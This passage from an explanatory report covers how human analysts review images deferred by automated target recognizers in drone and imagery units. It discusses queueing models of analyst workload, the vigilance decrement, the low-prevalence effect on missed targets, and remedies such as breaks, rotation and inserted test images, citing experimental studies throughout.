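
If a drone can run alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the formula gives ten drones per operator when there is no waiting. An average wait of two minutes reduces that to four. In the experiment, including waiting time lowered the predicted number by up to 67 percent, and most of the waiting came from problems the operator hadn't noticed. Even when the software handled everything except exceptions, waiting caused by unnoticed problems lowered the prediction by 36 percent.

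That last arrangement is the closest to deferral. The Erlang C calculation assumes that a free analyst opens the next case at once. An analyst who is watching a feed or reading chat may not notice a new case, so the real wait will be longer than the calculated one even when utilization is low.

In a later experiment with 74 participants, *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) found that these lapses got worse with load, and vehicles waited longer for attention when operators were busier. Adding this relation to a computer simulation made it reproduce the participants' results more accurately and make better predictions for other mixes of vehicles. This is better evidence than the 70 percent rule because it shows delay rising with utilization and doesn't depend on a single cutoff.

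There is weaker evidence that people also slow down when they have too little to do. The usual argument for it is the Yerkes–Dodson law, a 1908 proposal that performance is best at moderate arousal and falls off on either side. Hart calls the curve notional and notes that researchers had reported steep drops only at high workload. In Hart's own experiment, 30 people each spent four hours supervising simulated vehicles that required their attention about 2 percent of the time. They were busy for 11 percent of the four hours, mostly with work they had set themselves, and distracted for 44 percent. They did better on some measures than people in an earlier, busier experiment, and worse on others.

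*Boredom and distraction in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* describes a four-hour experiment in which operators had to act only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Their reaction times generally got shorter over the session, even though they became less able to stay focused on the task. Fast responses to a prompt are therefore poor evidence that an operator is watching closely. But the results suggest that a lightly loaded analyst may still open a deferred case promptly when the software announces it.

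### A model in which review time depends on recent work

Ketan Savla and Emilio Frazzoli, also at MIT, put the idea of a best level of busyness into a queueing model. In *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, Savla and Frazzoli (2009) describe the operator's state with a number x between 0 and 1. It rises while the operator works and falls during a pause:

rate of change of x = (b − x) ÷ τ

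Here b is 1 when the operator is working and 0 otherwise, and τ sets how quickly past work stops mattering. With τ at 150 seconds, the value Siew later used, a rested operator who works nonstop reaches an x of 0.86 in five minutes. The model therefore tracks how busy someone has been in the last few minutes and doesn't cover the tiredness that builds up over a shift.

The time to complete a task depends on x when the task begins. Siew illustrates this with a curve for the decision times of people classifying targets in a drone simulation:

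task time in seconds = 229x² − 267x + 99

An operator who has long been idle would take 99 seconds to finish a task. The time falls to 21 seconds at an x of about 0.58, then rises to 61 seconds for an operator who never stops. An operator working nonstop would finish about 59 tasks an hour, compared with roughly 105 if short pauses kept them busy about two-thirds of the time.

Savla and Frazzoli proved that a simple rule maximizes the rate of tasks such an operator can handle. The software assigns a new task only when the operator is free and x is at or below a fixed threshold, so a task may wait even when the operator is free. If tasks arrive faster than this rule can handle, the backlog will grow under any other schedule too. Their proof covers one operator and identical tasks arriving at even intervals, whereas tasks in a firefight vary and arrive irregularly. Later researchers have relaxed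 some of these assumptions. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component (2019)*, a survey, describes a version in which the operator's speed keeps changing during a task.

The mathematics is sound, but whether people behave like this is much less certain. In a 2012 paper, *A Dynamical Queue Approach to Intelligent Task Management for Human Operators*, Frazzoli and Savla called their evidence about human operators preliminary. Siew notes that data are scarce at low levels of busyness, so the left side of the curve is unreliable. On the right side, task times and busyness would rise together even if nobody slowed down, because hard tasks take longer and a run of them keeps an operator busier.

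Siew tried the rule on 26 people answering multiple-choice word analogies. The software first estimated how each person's speed and error rate varied with x, then chose a threshold for that person. It applied the rule to only 16 people, because the other ten either had curves that bent the wrong way or answered too slowly to give enough data. Of the 16, the software classified 13 as working at a speed that depended on load. These 13 answered about 20 percent faster under the rule than in an earlier stretch with heavier work, but ten of them also made more errors. The experiment had no period without pacing, and leaving out people who didn't fit the model biases the results in its favor.

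An exploitation unit shouldn't count on forced pauses to nearly double its output, but the model is a reason to be careful with calculations like Erlang C near full load. If analysts slow down when cases come without a break, each review takes longer, utilization rises further, and the queue grows even at a deferral rate that the calculation had indicated was safe.

### How long a review takes

The example assumes that a review takes two minutes, and few measurements could replace that assumption. *Cognitive Load Assessment for Intelligence Analysts through FMV (FMV) Analytics* (Wilson and Patel, 2015) reports some of the closest, which the Army gathered in 2014 while testing a system for searching stored drone video. Experienced soldiers had ten minutes in each of four scenarios to look for a specified target. In two of the scenarios, they could filter out poor-quality video.

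| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Videos returned by a search | 14.1 | 6.3 |
| Videos viewed | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| Main targets found | 57 percent | 80 percent |
| Average time to find the target | 2.55 minutes | 5.97 minutes |

Average times were longer with the filter, but they cover only the targets analysts found. Wilson and Patel think that without the filter analysts found mostly the obvious targets. If everyone who failed used the full ten minutes, the average time per scenario was about 5.8 minutes without the filter and 6.8 minutes with it. On that assumption, analysts found about six targets per hour of searching without the filter and seven with it.

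Workload estimates from the analysts' brain activity were the same in both conditions. Wilson and Patel's charts of mouse clicks cover eight analysts and the workload estimates cover six. These numbers are too small for standard statistical tests, and the differences could easily be chance.

The soldiers' task was also larger than reviewing a deferred case. They had to choose videos and search through them, and nearly all their clicks were to play, pause or skip. A recognizer that defers a case takes the analyst straight to the right frame, which should save most of the time spent finding it. The decision times in Siew's curve, mostly between 20 and 60 seconds, may be closer to the time a single judgment takes, but they come from a simulation. An analyst with real imagery may have to replay the minute before the sighting, compare an older picture or ask the sensor operator for another look.

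Before allowing for any waiting, three analysts can review 360 cases an hour if each case takes 30 seconds, but only 30 if each takes six minutes. A unit can narrow that range by recording when analysts open and close each case. It should keep the times for live video and still images separate and include the cases that analysts gave up on. If it averages only the cases they settled, it will repeat the distortion in the Army's figures and overestimate how many cases the team can take.

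## How attention declines during a watch

During the Second World War, British aircrew on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the small blips that showed German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to pay attention, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

Mackworth reduced the job to a simple test in which observers watched a pointer move around a dial in small, equal steps and reported its rare double steps. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Research Council chapter about tank crews, detection fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this fall in detection, or the slowing of responses that often accompanies it, the vigilance decrement. In many later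 experiments, the fall was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

An analyst on a 12-hour shift may therefore experience most of the decline in attention within the first hour. A deferred case that arrives five minutes into a watch may get a better review than it would 40 minutes later, even if the queue has not grown and the analyst is no busier.

### Three ways to lose the same two targets

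Hits can fall because the observer's sensitivity drops, the criterion becomes stricter, or the observer is not looking. The observer in the earlier example found 16 of the 20 targets in 1,000 cases. Suppose that later in the watch the same observer finds only 14 of 20 targets in another 1,000 cases. The table gives three hypothetical explanations for the drop.

| | Hits (of 20) | False alarms (of 980) | Sensitivity, d′ | Criterion, c |
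|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 16 | 49 | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 14 | 24 | 2.49 | 0.72 |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 14 | 90 | 1.85 | 0.40 |
| Later, ignoring one case in eight | 14 | 43 | 2.23 | 0.59 |

If only the observer's criterion has changed, a supervisor can recover the two lost targets by asking to hear about doubtful cases, which would add about 25 false alarms. If sensitivity has fallen, the same request would also recover the two targets, but false alarms would rise from 90 to about 153, so the observer needs a rest or a clearer picture.

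In the last row, the observer daydreams through one case in eight and handles the others with the same eyesight and judgment as before. The formulas still show lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion, because an observer who isn't looking produces neither hits nor false alarms. Asking the observer to report doubtful sightings doesn't help with cases they never looked at, so the remedy here is to get them to look.

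### What causes the decline

Researchers have disagreed about the cause of the decline since 1963, when two experiments reached opposite conclusions. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, describes both. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers became stricter about reporting a signal while their sensitivity held steady. Jane Mackworth and a colleague, whose observers had to respond much more often, found that sensitivity fell.

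To reconcile such results, Raja Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and observers must compare each one with a standard held in memory. This fit the experiments published by then, but See and colleagues later analyzed 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in a much wider range of tasks.

Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that many of these losses might not be real. In an easy task, observers raise almost no false alarms. If they then become stricter about what they count as a target, their hits fall but their false alarms can barely fall, so the formula shows a drop in sensitivity even though their sensitivity hasn't changed. The researchers asked people to pick out words for four-legged animals and mixed in words for other animals, which were easy to mistake for targets. When they compared responses to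 the targets and these near misses, the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared, but the stricter criterion remained. Critics replied that the researchers had ignored much of the earlier evidence, and the 2025 review supports this criticism.

A recent experiment avoids part of this difficulty by requiring an answer every time. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, showed people a stream of images that stayed on screen for 1.64 seconds or, one time in ten, for 2.04 seconds. People had to judge every image "short" or "long", so the researchers could tell a "short" judgment from a failure to respond. Over time people reported fewer of the long images and raised fewer false alarms. Their criterion became stricter, and their sensitivity didn't measurably change. Failures to respond also became more common,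 but they didn't account for the shift. Searching a picture for a hidden vehicle is quite different from judging durations, so an analyst's sensitivity could still fall.

Observers adopt a stricter criterion partly because they learn how rare targets are. They usually begin a session expecting more targets than they will get, and report fewer as they discover their mistake. Craig examined 30 published studies in 1978 and found that the results fitted this account well. If it is right, part of the decrement is a sensible adjustment rather than a failure of attention, though the unit still misses targets as a result.

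A second explanation is that watching uses up some limited mental resource faster than the brain can restore it. People rate these apparently restful tasks as hard work, and laboratory watches have raised their levels of stress hormones. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a 2025 review, cites experiments in which harder tasks produced a steeper decline and lack of sleep made it worse. Using memory seems especially demanding. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination*, published in 2026, describes an experiment in which accuracy fell further when people had to remember locations than when they had to remember other things. If so, an analyst's performance should decline less when last week's image is on the screen beside today's than when the analyst has to remember it.

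The pace of work also affects detection. In *Cyber Vigilance* (Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues, 2016), 24 people watched simulated internet traffic for 40 minutes and looked for repeated addresses. Detection stayed near 80 percent for half an hour and dropped to 69 percent in the last ten minutes. People whose display refreshed eight times a minute found 89 percent of the repeated addresses, while those whose display refreshed 16 times found 66 percent. Widening a recognizer's deferral band, so that it refers more cases to analysts, gives them more to inspect per minute. They may then miss more of the targets in the cases they open, even before a queue forms.

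Other researchers think attention declines because the task gives people too little to do, and is so dull that they respond automatically or start thinking about something else. *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, from 2025, lists a tendency to mind-wander among the reasons that some people decline more than others. Mackworth's results offer some support, because a telephone call in the middle of the watch restored performance, and a call seems too short to replenish a depleted resource. But he also found that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which is hard to explain if the decline is simply due to a lack of effort.

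Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still describe the cause of the decline as a central open question. According to the 2025 review, there is probably no single answer, and different parts of an analyst's job do seem to lead to different failures. An analyst watching an empty road is most likely to let their attention wander or to stop expecting anything to appear. An analyst who has to compare blurred vehicles with remembered shapes in quick succession is more likely to lose sensitivity. The most consistent finding across the experiments is a shift to a stricter criterion, so a supervisor who sees hits fall should check whether false alarms have also fallen before concluding that analysts can no longer see the targets.

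### Soldiers watching a map for two hours

Most of this research used tasks unlike any in a ground station. A study by the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations* (Kelley, Hayes and colleagues, 2020), used a somewhat closer task. Twenty-two soldiers sat in a drone simulator and watched a map on a tablet. They pressed one key when a symbol on the map changed and another when an enemy symbol appeared. They watched for two hours at 4 events a minute and two hours at 19 events a minute, with a 15-minute break in between. The researchers varied which rate came first.

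At the low rate, the soldiers got about 92 percent of responses right in the first 15 minutes, 88 percent in the next 15, and roughly 80 percent for the remaining hour and a half. With 60 events every 15 minutes, errors would rise from about 5 to 12 in each period.

At the high rate, accuracy on the first day averaged about 91 percent and didn't fall significantly. Twenty of the soldiers provided usable data when they repeated the task on another day, and their accuracy at the high rate was significantly better in the first 15 minutes than from the half-hour mark until 15 minutes before the end. These mixed results don't clearly show that keeping people busy protects their attention.

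The response times are harder to interpret. Averaged over both rates, the soldiers took 1.04 seconds to respond in the first 15 minutes and 1.28 seconds in the third 15 minutes. According to the report's text, they were slower at the low rate, but its printed averages are 1.05 seconds at the low rate and 1.45 at the high rate. The researchers may have swapped the two figures, since they repeat in their discussion that responses were quicker at the high rate, but it is unclear from the report which is right.

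There are other reasons to treat the exact percentages with caution. Delays during the pandemic cut the number of participants. The first analysis of accuracy, which combined the two rates, found no significant effect. The decline at the low rate appeared only when the researchers analyzed that rate separately, and it was just at the usual threshold for significance. None of the soldiers was specifically a drone operator. They also had to go without caffeine for 16 hours, which may have made habitual coffee drinkers less alert than usual. Kelley and colleagues report the percentage of correct responses, which doesn't show whether the soldiers saw less or became less willing to respond.

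The timing of the decline is more believable than its size because the timing agrees with many earlier experiments. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes a test that found a similar problem among sentries. Soldiers in a simulated foxhole spent three hours watching for pop-up silhouettes of enemy troops. They took longer to detect the silhouettes as time went on, and the researchers suggested limiting sentry duty to an hour or less.

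### Supervising four drones with unreliable help

A 2019 experiment funded by the Air Force was closer to a setup in which software passes cases to a person. At the University of Central Florida, 131 students each supervised four simulated drones for two hours. As the drones passed their targets, images arrived in two queues. In one, students had to count green diamonds among other shapes. In the other, software had marked the tanks it classified as hostile, and students had to check the marks before authorizing or refusing a strike. Friendly and enemy tanks differed only slightly in proportions and gun length.

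The software recommended an answer for every image, and the student confirmed or changed it. The advice was right 86.7 percent of the time for about half the students and 60 percent of the time for the others. An unopened image disappeared from the counting queue after 30 seconds and from the tank queue after 20. The students also had smaller jobs, such as answering chat messages and clicking on unidentified aircraft, but the total came to only about two tasks a minute.

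Students with the poor software judged the tanks with about the same accuracy throughout the first 45 minutes. Their accuracy then fell over the next hour and recovered sharply in the last 15 minutes. Students with the better software showed a milder version of the same pattern. On the counting task, accuracy fluctuated in the first hour and showed no lasting decline in the second.

The decline began later than in most laboratory watches. The researchers suggested that light work drains mental resources slowly, so the harder task suffers only after about an hour. Switching among several kinds of work may also have let the students recover. The late improvement is easier to explain. The students could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes, and people often make an extra effort when they know a task is almost over. An exploitation crew often can't predict when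 the important moment will come, so it can't count on that extra effort.

Students also let more images expire unopened after the first 45 minutes, whichever software they used. This looks more like falling motivation than worsening eyesight. In a real unit, it would appear in the queue figures as lost capacity, even if the number of analysts, the arrival rate and the time per review had not changed.

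On the tank task, students accepted the software's recommendations less often as time went on, especially when the software was poor. At first they agreed with it more often than its accuracy justified, and by the end less often. The researchers had expected tired people to rely on the software more, to save effort. They tentatively suggest that judging the software's advice is itself a task, so tired students stopped doing it. For students whose software was right 86.7 percent of the time, saving effort this way meant ignoring advice that was usually correct.

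Each student received only seven to nine images of each kind per 15-minute period, so the results for any single period are limited evidence. The software's accuracy also varied slightly between periods, and the students were novices with about an hour of training.

In an earlier drone simulation, Gunn and colleagues found in 2005 that detection of threat warnings fell during a target-finding task lasting only 32 minutes. In a 2007 follow-up, Parsons and colleagues let people use the mouse to destroy each threat they detected, and the decline disappeared. Acting on a detection may have kept people engaged, but they also learned from it that the detection had mattered. Analysts who pass a sighting to a pilot and hear the reply are in much like the second situation, while an analyst who clicks "confirm" on a deferred image and never learns what happened is closer to the first.

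Hart ran a four-hour experiment in Cummings's laboratory that tested what people do when they are free to look away. Participants had phones, books and the internet, and each shared the room with two others. From video recordings, Hart estimated that they gave the mission their full attention 34 percent of the time and divided their attention between the mission and something else 22 percent of the time. The share of fully attentive time fell over the first three hours and then leveled off. Only four targets appeared, one an hour, so the experiment gives little evidence of how detection changed.

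More attentive people tended to perform better, but the relation was weak. The best performer was fully attentive for 75 percent of the session. The second-best spent much of the session in a political argument, during which they returned to the mission about 42 times an hour, or once every 85 seconds. That was often enough because the vehicles were slow and events could wait a minute or two. An analyst who looked back at that rate would miss most images that expire after 20 seconds.

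### Whether the laboratory exaggerates the problem

Critics often object that experimenters create the decline they measure. They put someone alone in front of a dull display, take away any control over it and forbid breaks. The psychologist Peter Hancock argued in 2013 that such conditions produce the boredom that researchers then report as a limit of human attention. People who monitor displays for a living stretch, talk to colleagues and switch to other tasks. An analyst watching a drone feed calls out events while a colleague types, which is far more active than waiting for a pointer to jump.

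Some experiments support the objection. In the 1960s J. A. Adams and colleagues had people spend several hours monitoring complex displays with 6 to 36 places where a signal could appear. They found little or no decline, but the observers still missed many signals. A consistently low detection rate is no better for the unit than a declining one, so a planner needs to know both the rate and how quickly it falls.

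*Vigilance Decrements in a Sustained Attention Task* (French, Carretta and Flach, 2011) used a task much more like video exploitation. Sixteen staff at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base watched two simulated video feeds of street intersections for 45 minutes, looking for 11 kinds of suspicious behavior amid ordinary city life. A suspicious behavior occurred about every two and a half minutes and typically stayed visible for 11 seconds, much longer than the flashes in many laboratory tests. Detections still fell from the first 15 minutes to the second, then partly recovered.

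False alarms followed the same course, falling in the second period and rising in the third. Because both moved together, a change in the observers' criterion or in how much they were looking explains the pattern better than worse eyesight does. The training may have contributed, since targets were three times as common in practice as in the test and observers may have started out expecting too many. The pattern is only suggestive, though, because there were 16 observers and about six targets in each 15-minute period.

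Joel Warm, a psychologist who studied vigilance for more than 50 years, answered the objection more broadly. Automation removes the active part of the job and leaves a person to supervise, however well engineers design the display. The problem was also first noticed in the field, among motivated aircrew hunting submarines in wartime. Real watches can be worse than laboratory ones in some respects, because events are usually rarer and a quiet spell can end without warning.

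In 1975, Krulewitz and colleagues tested the effect of abruptly changing how fast events arrived. People who moved from a slow rate to a fast one detected considerably fewer signals than people who had worked at the fast rate throughout. A crew that has watched an empty road for hours may face the same disadvantage when a firefight breaks out and its workload rises.

The objection shows that planners shouldn't apply the percentage decline measured in a laboratory clock test to a drone crew. It is less convincing as a reason to expect no decline, because declines also appeared in the simulations with realistic video, queued images and armed sentries. Reviewing deferred cases should protect attention in one way, since each new case prompts the analyst to look. But the recognizer defers the ambiguous images, which take the most effort to review.

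### Breaks, rotation and other remedies

Breaks have the longest record of success. Mackworth found that a half-hour break reduced or removed the decline. Much shorter breaks can also help. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, detection fell much less and responses slowed less in a group that stopped for 30 seconds every five minutes than in a group that watched without interruption.

Such breaks would take up about a tenth of the watch, so they are practical only if the analysts have spare capacity. Three analysts who could clear 90 cases an hour without breaks would clear about 81 with them. At the 13 percent deferral rate in the earlier example, 78 cases arrive each hour, so utilization would rise from 87 to 96 percent. If the breaks have the same effect as making every review slightly longer, the average wait would grow from 3.8 to about 19 minutes. To keep the old wait, the unit would have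 to cut the deferral rate to between 11 and 12 percent or add another analyst.

Rotation gives each watcher a rest from the screen without leaving it empty. The Army results at the low rate give a rough idea of the benefit. If a swap fully restores attention and costs nothing in itself, average accuracy would be:

| Length of each watch | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two hours | 82.5 percent |
| One hour | 85 percent |
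| 30 minutes | 90 percent |

Swapping watchers every hour recovers only a small part of the loss, because most of the decline happens in the first half hour. Half-hour swaps look much better, but they mean 23 handovers in a 12-hour shift instead of 11, and each new watcher has to learn what is on the screen. Tickner's group found a lower detection rate in the second hour of watching but no measurable benefit from half-hour sessions. A unit should therefore try shorter watches on its own feeds before reorganizing its shifts around them.

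What analysts do away from the live feed also affects how well they watch it when they return. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports an experiment in which people who had been monitoring two things at once did worse just after switching to one than people who had monitored one all along. An analyst who leaves the feed to clear a backlog of difficult deferred items may therefore be less attentive on returning than one who took a break.

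Varied work seems to help when it replaces some of the watching, but to hurt when it competes with it. In the low-workload simulation with four drones, varied work delayed the decline, and in Parsons's experiment, letting people act on what they found eliminated the decline. But people detect fewer signals when they do two vigilance tasks at the same time. On the soldiers' second day, Kelley and colleagues gave some of them a second task, keeping a drone's camera pointed at a target by hand. Others wore a visor that shone bright blue-green light into their eyes for five minutes before each two-hour block. The groups had only five or ten people each, and the researchers called the results inconclusive.

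The benefit of interruptions may depend on their timing. In a 2007 experiment, St. John and Risser interrupted people each time they missed a target, either with an alarm or with spoken digits to put in order. Misses fell by about 30 percent, and the alarm worked as well as the digit exercise. French and colleagues tried similar interruptions at partly random times and found no benefit, but the tasks also differed, so timing may not fully explain the different results. A working unit can't sound an alarm after each miss because it doesn't know when one has happened. St. John and Risser used misses as a stand-in for a body sensor that would detect fading attention, so the usefulness of their result depends on how well such a sensor would work.

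Experiments that put two people on the same watch have had mixed results. Pairs did better than people working alone in some, no better in others, and worse in at least one. If each person finds 80 percent of targets and their misses are independent, together they should find 96 percent. But their misses may not be independent, because two people bored by the same empty road may well look away at the same time, or each may rely on the other.

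The evidence for feedback is stronger. Mackworth found that telling observers how they were doing reduced the decline. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) reports that the effect of periodic feedback depends partly on a person's cognitive ability. Analysts seldom learn what they missed, so a unit would need some cases with known answers to give them useful feedback. Long practice can also help. In a 1981 experiment, people who had practiced a detection task for several hundred trials until it became automatic showed no decline. Such practice is more likely to help analysts detect a fixed symbol on a display than a half-hidden vehicle that looks different every time.

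## Why rare targets are missed even by fresh analysts

Even a well-rested analyst at the start of a watch can miss targets because they are rare. People miss a larger share of targets when fewer of the cases they examine contain one, which is called the prevalence effect. If 50 of 100 satellite images show a missile launcher, the analyst will probably find most of the launchers. If the same 50 images are part of a set of 5,000, the analyst will probably miss more launchers, even though the images are just as clear.

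The psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005, using simulated baggage X-rays, that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in 100 did.

The vigilance decrement develops over time on watch, but the prevalence effect can set in within a few dozen cases. In most vigilance experiments, a signal appears only briefly, so a moment's inattention is enough to miss it. The prevalence effect makes readers miss rare targets even in screening images, which, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, stay up until the reader chooses to move on.

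The effects of target rarity and time on task can add up. Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025), in *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, had 56 people watch for images that stayed on screen slightly longer than the rest. These targets made up 10, 15 or 20 percent of the stream. People told targets from non-targets better when targets were more common, but detection still declined over time. Making targets somewhat more common therefore wouldn't remove the need for breaks.

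### Evidence from professionals and moving displays

The best evidence from working experts comes from breast cancer screening. Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload, slowly enough to keep cancers at about 1 percent of cases. None of the 14 radiologists reported noticing the added cases, and they missed 30 percent of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a three-hour session that they knew was a test, and missed 12 percent of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

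The clinic and the test differed in more than prevalence, but motivation is an unlikely explanation. The radiologists had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they thought every patient was real.

Airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a 2013 study in which screeners checked five sets of bags for weapons, which were common only in the fourth set. They detected a larger share of the weapons in that set and continued to do better in the fifth, when weapons were rare again. Having some training doesn't seem to remove the problem. *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees* reports that trainees and novices had similar miss rates, and that miss rates fell from 29 to 13 percent when targets became more common.

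How rarely each kind of target appears matters, as well as how rarely targets appear overall. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, examined millions of searches by players of a baggage-screening game. Players found 92 percent of the prohibited items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rare and common items were different objects, so some of the gap may come from how hard each one was to recognize. Still, an analyst who regularly finds trucks could be poorly prepared to spot a missile launcher that rarely appears.

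Drone video also contains movement. In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) worked with a US Navy laboratory to compare still displays with displays in which 24 letters drifted across the screen. Each target was visible for about six seconds. Averaged over both kinds of display, people found 48 percent of targets when targets appeared in 40 percent of the six-second periods, and 44 percent when they appeared in 10 percent. The drop was about the same for still and moving letters, but moving targets were harder to find, and people found only 37 percent of them when they were rare.

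None of these experiments used aerial or satellite images, so the size of the effect in imagery exploitation is uncertain. One reason to expect overhead imagery to be difficult, given in *Benchmarking Human Performance for Visual Search of Aerial Images*, is that targets of the same class can differ greatly in color, resolution and how much of them is hidden. According to the same paper, people who find an obvious target often miss a fainter one in the same picture.

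### Stricter judgments and shorter searches

Researchers usually explain the prevalence effect in two ways. When targets are rare, people may demand more evidence before calling something a target, or they may stop searching sooner. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) notes that rare targets typically bring fewer false alarms as well as fewer hits. Demanding more evidence would reduce both.

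In easy searches, people fall into a rhythm of answering "no" and press the button too quickly, and they catch many of these mistakes if they can correct their last answer. But habit doesn't fully explain why people miss rare targets. Wolfe and Van Wert tested the idea by putting targets in 98 percent of simulated bags, which made "yes" the routine answer. Habit alone should have made the "yes" answers faster. Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010) quotes their summary, which reports that false alarms rose but "yes" answers got no faster.

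Timing and eye tracking provide evidence that people search for less time when targets are rare. In Becker's still displays, people took 3.9 seconds to decide that no target was present when targets were rare, and 4.2 seconds when they were more common. In an earlier eye-tracking study that Becker and colleagues cite, people had never looked directly at 76 percent of the targets they missed, and had looked at the other 24 percent without recognizing them.

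The mammography results fit a mixture of both. Applying the usual formulas to the averages gives a d′ of about 1.8 in the test and 1.4 in the clinic, and a criterion of −0.28 in the test and 0.16 in the clinic. In the clinic, the radiologists were less willing to call a case abnormal, and they also appeared to be worse at telling abnormal cases from normal ones. Ending searches early could account for the lower d′, just as ignored cases lowered it in the earlier example.

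Early stopping can't fully explain the results for moving displays, where people had no "absent" button. Becker's group suggests that when targets are rare, an object has to stand out more before people examine it.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Sixty people each searched 1,420 displays of letters and, after about one in four searches, reported whether their minds had wandered. Mind wandering often predicted misses so well that adding prevalence to the statistical model didn't improve it. However, the differences between models were small, and the researchers conclude that prevalence probably also has some direct effect.

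Two of the study's results support that caution. Rare targets made "absent" answers faster, but mind wandering made them slower. Low prevalence also increased reported mind wandering after displays that contained a target, but not clearly after displays without one. People could not know beforehand which displays had targets, so finding one may have made them more inclined to say they had been concentrating.

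For a deferred case, the stricter criterion is probably the bigger concern, because the recognizer usually points to the doubtful object and the analyst doesn't have to find it. People still miss rare targets when they don't have to search. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an experiment in which students judged pictures of single blood cells. When 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51 percent of the cancerous ones. In another experiment, people first chose the object most like a target and then decided whether it was one. They still missed targets more often when targets were rare, because the bias returned at the second step, which is much like an analyst's decision about a deferred case.

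### How the cutoffs change prevalence in the queue

The recognizer's cutoffs determine how many real targets and how many empty cases reach the analysts. Raising the upper cutoff from the earlier 0.9 to 0.95 adds cases that the program would have accepted, which are more likely than the rest of the queue to be real. Lowering the bottom cutoff from 0.2 to 0.1 adds cases that it would have rejected. Nearly all of those should be empty, so the analysts' workload grows while the prevalence of real targets falls.

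The table compares a narrow and a wide deferral band for the queueing example's recognizer, which examines 600 cases an hour. The target counts are invented. The miss rates assume an increase of about four percentage points each time prevalence halves, which fits the two results from the 2005 experiment.

| Over ten hours | Narrow band | Wide band |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral rate | 5 percent | 10 percent |
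| Cases deferred | 300 | 600 |
| Real targets among them | 60 | 62 |
| Prevalence | 20 percent | 10 percent |
| Share of targets missed | 12 percent | 16 percent |
| Targets found | 53 | 52 |
| Review time at two minutes a case | 10 hours | 20 hours |

The wide band includes two targets that the program would have rejected, but analysts find one fewer target overall and take twice as long. The extra 300 cases would need to contain at least three targets for analysts to find as many as they do with the narrow band. If they contained ten, analysts would find about 59 targets, so a wider band can still be worthwhile. A developer can estimate how many targets the extra cases contain by having people carefully check a sample of the cases just below the existing cutoff.

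The miss rates come from simulated baggage, so a difference of one target is too small to rely on. The direction of the difference matters more, because a unit that tests its analysts on a set where half the images contain targets will overestimate how many targets they find in a queue where one image in ten contains one.

### Inserted test images

Several obvious remedies have failed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven in 2007, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only brief periods of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also raised false alarms. Showing people which parts of a picture they hadn't looked at doesn't help, according to the title of *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*.

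In the 2007 experiment, people checked 1,000 simulated bags, 2 percent of which contained targets. The researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 more bags, half of them with targets, and told people whether their answers in the bursts were right. The miss rate for the rare targets fell to the rate in the bursts. But the bursts added 40 percent more images, and the benefit of each one wears off within a few dozen cases, so a unit would have to keep repeating the bursts.

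Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered the test images through the work instead, adding 50 images with known targets to every 250 real ones. This worked about as well as a single burst, and people found more rare targets without raising more false alarms. In a later version with eye tracking, people found 76 percent of the real targets when test images were added, compared with 68 percent without them.

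The improvement depended on which targets the researchers inserted. When people had to look for both Ts and Os but every test image contained a T, they found more Ts but no more Os. Test images of tanks may therefore do little to help analysts find missile launchers. The inserted targets needn't match the real ones exactly, though, because the 2007 bursts used different guns and knives from those in the real task.

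The results were less encouraging when targets were hard to tell from the background. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared inserting targets with having two people read every image, at the same workload per reader. With blurred spots that resembled tumors, inserting targets raised hits but nearly tripled false alarms, to about 20 percent, with no gain in sensitivity. Only 14 people did the first reading, so the comparison is imprecise. But deferred cases are more like blurred spots than clear letters, so some of a unit's extra hits would probably come from analysts being more willing to report a target.

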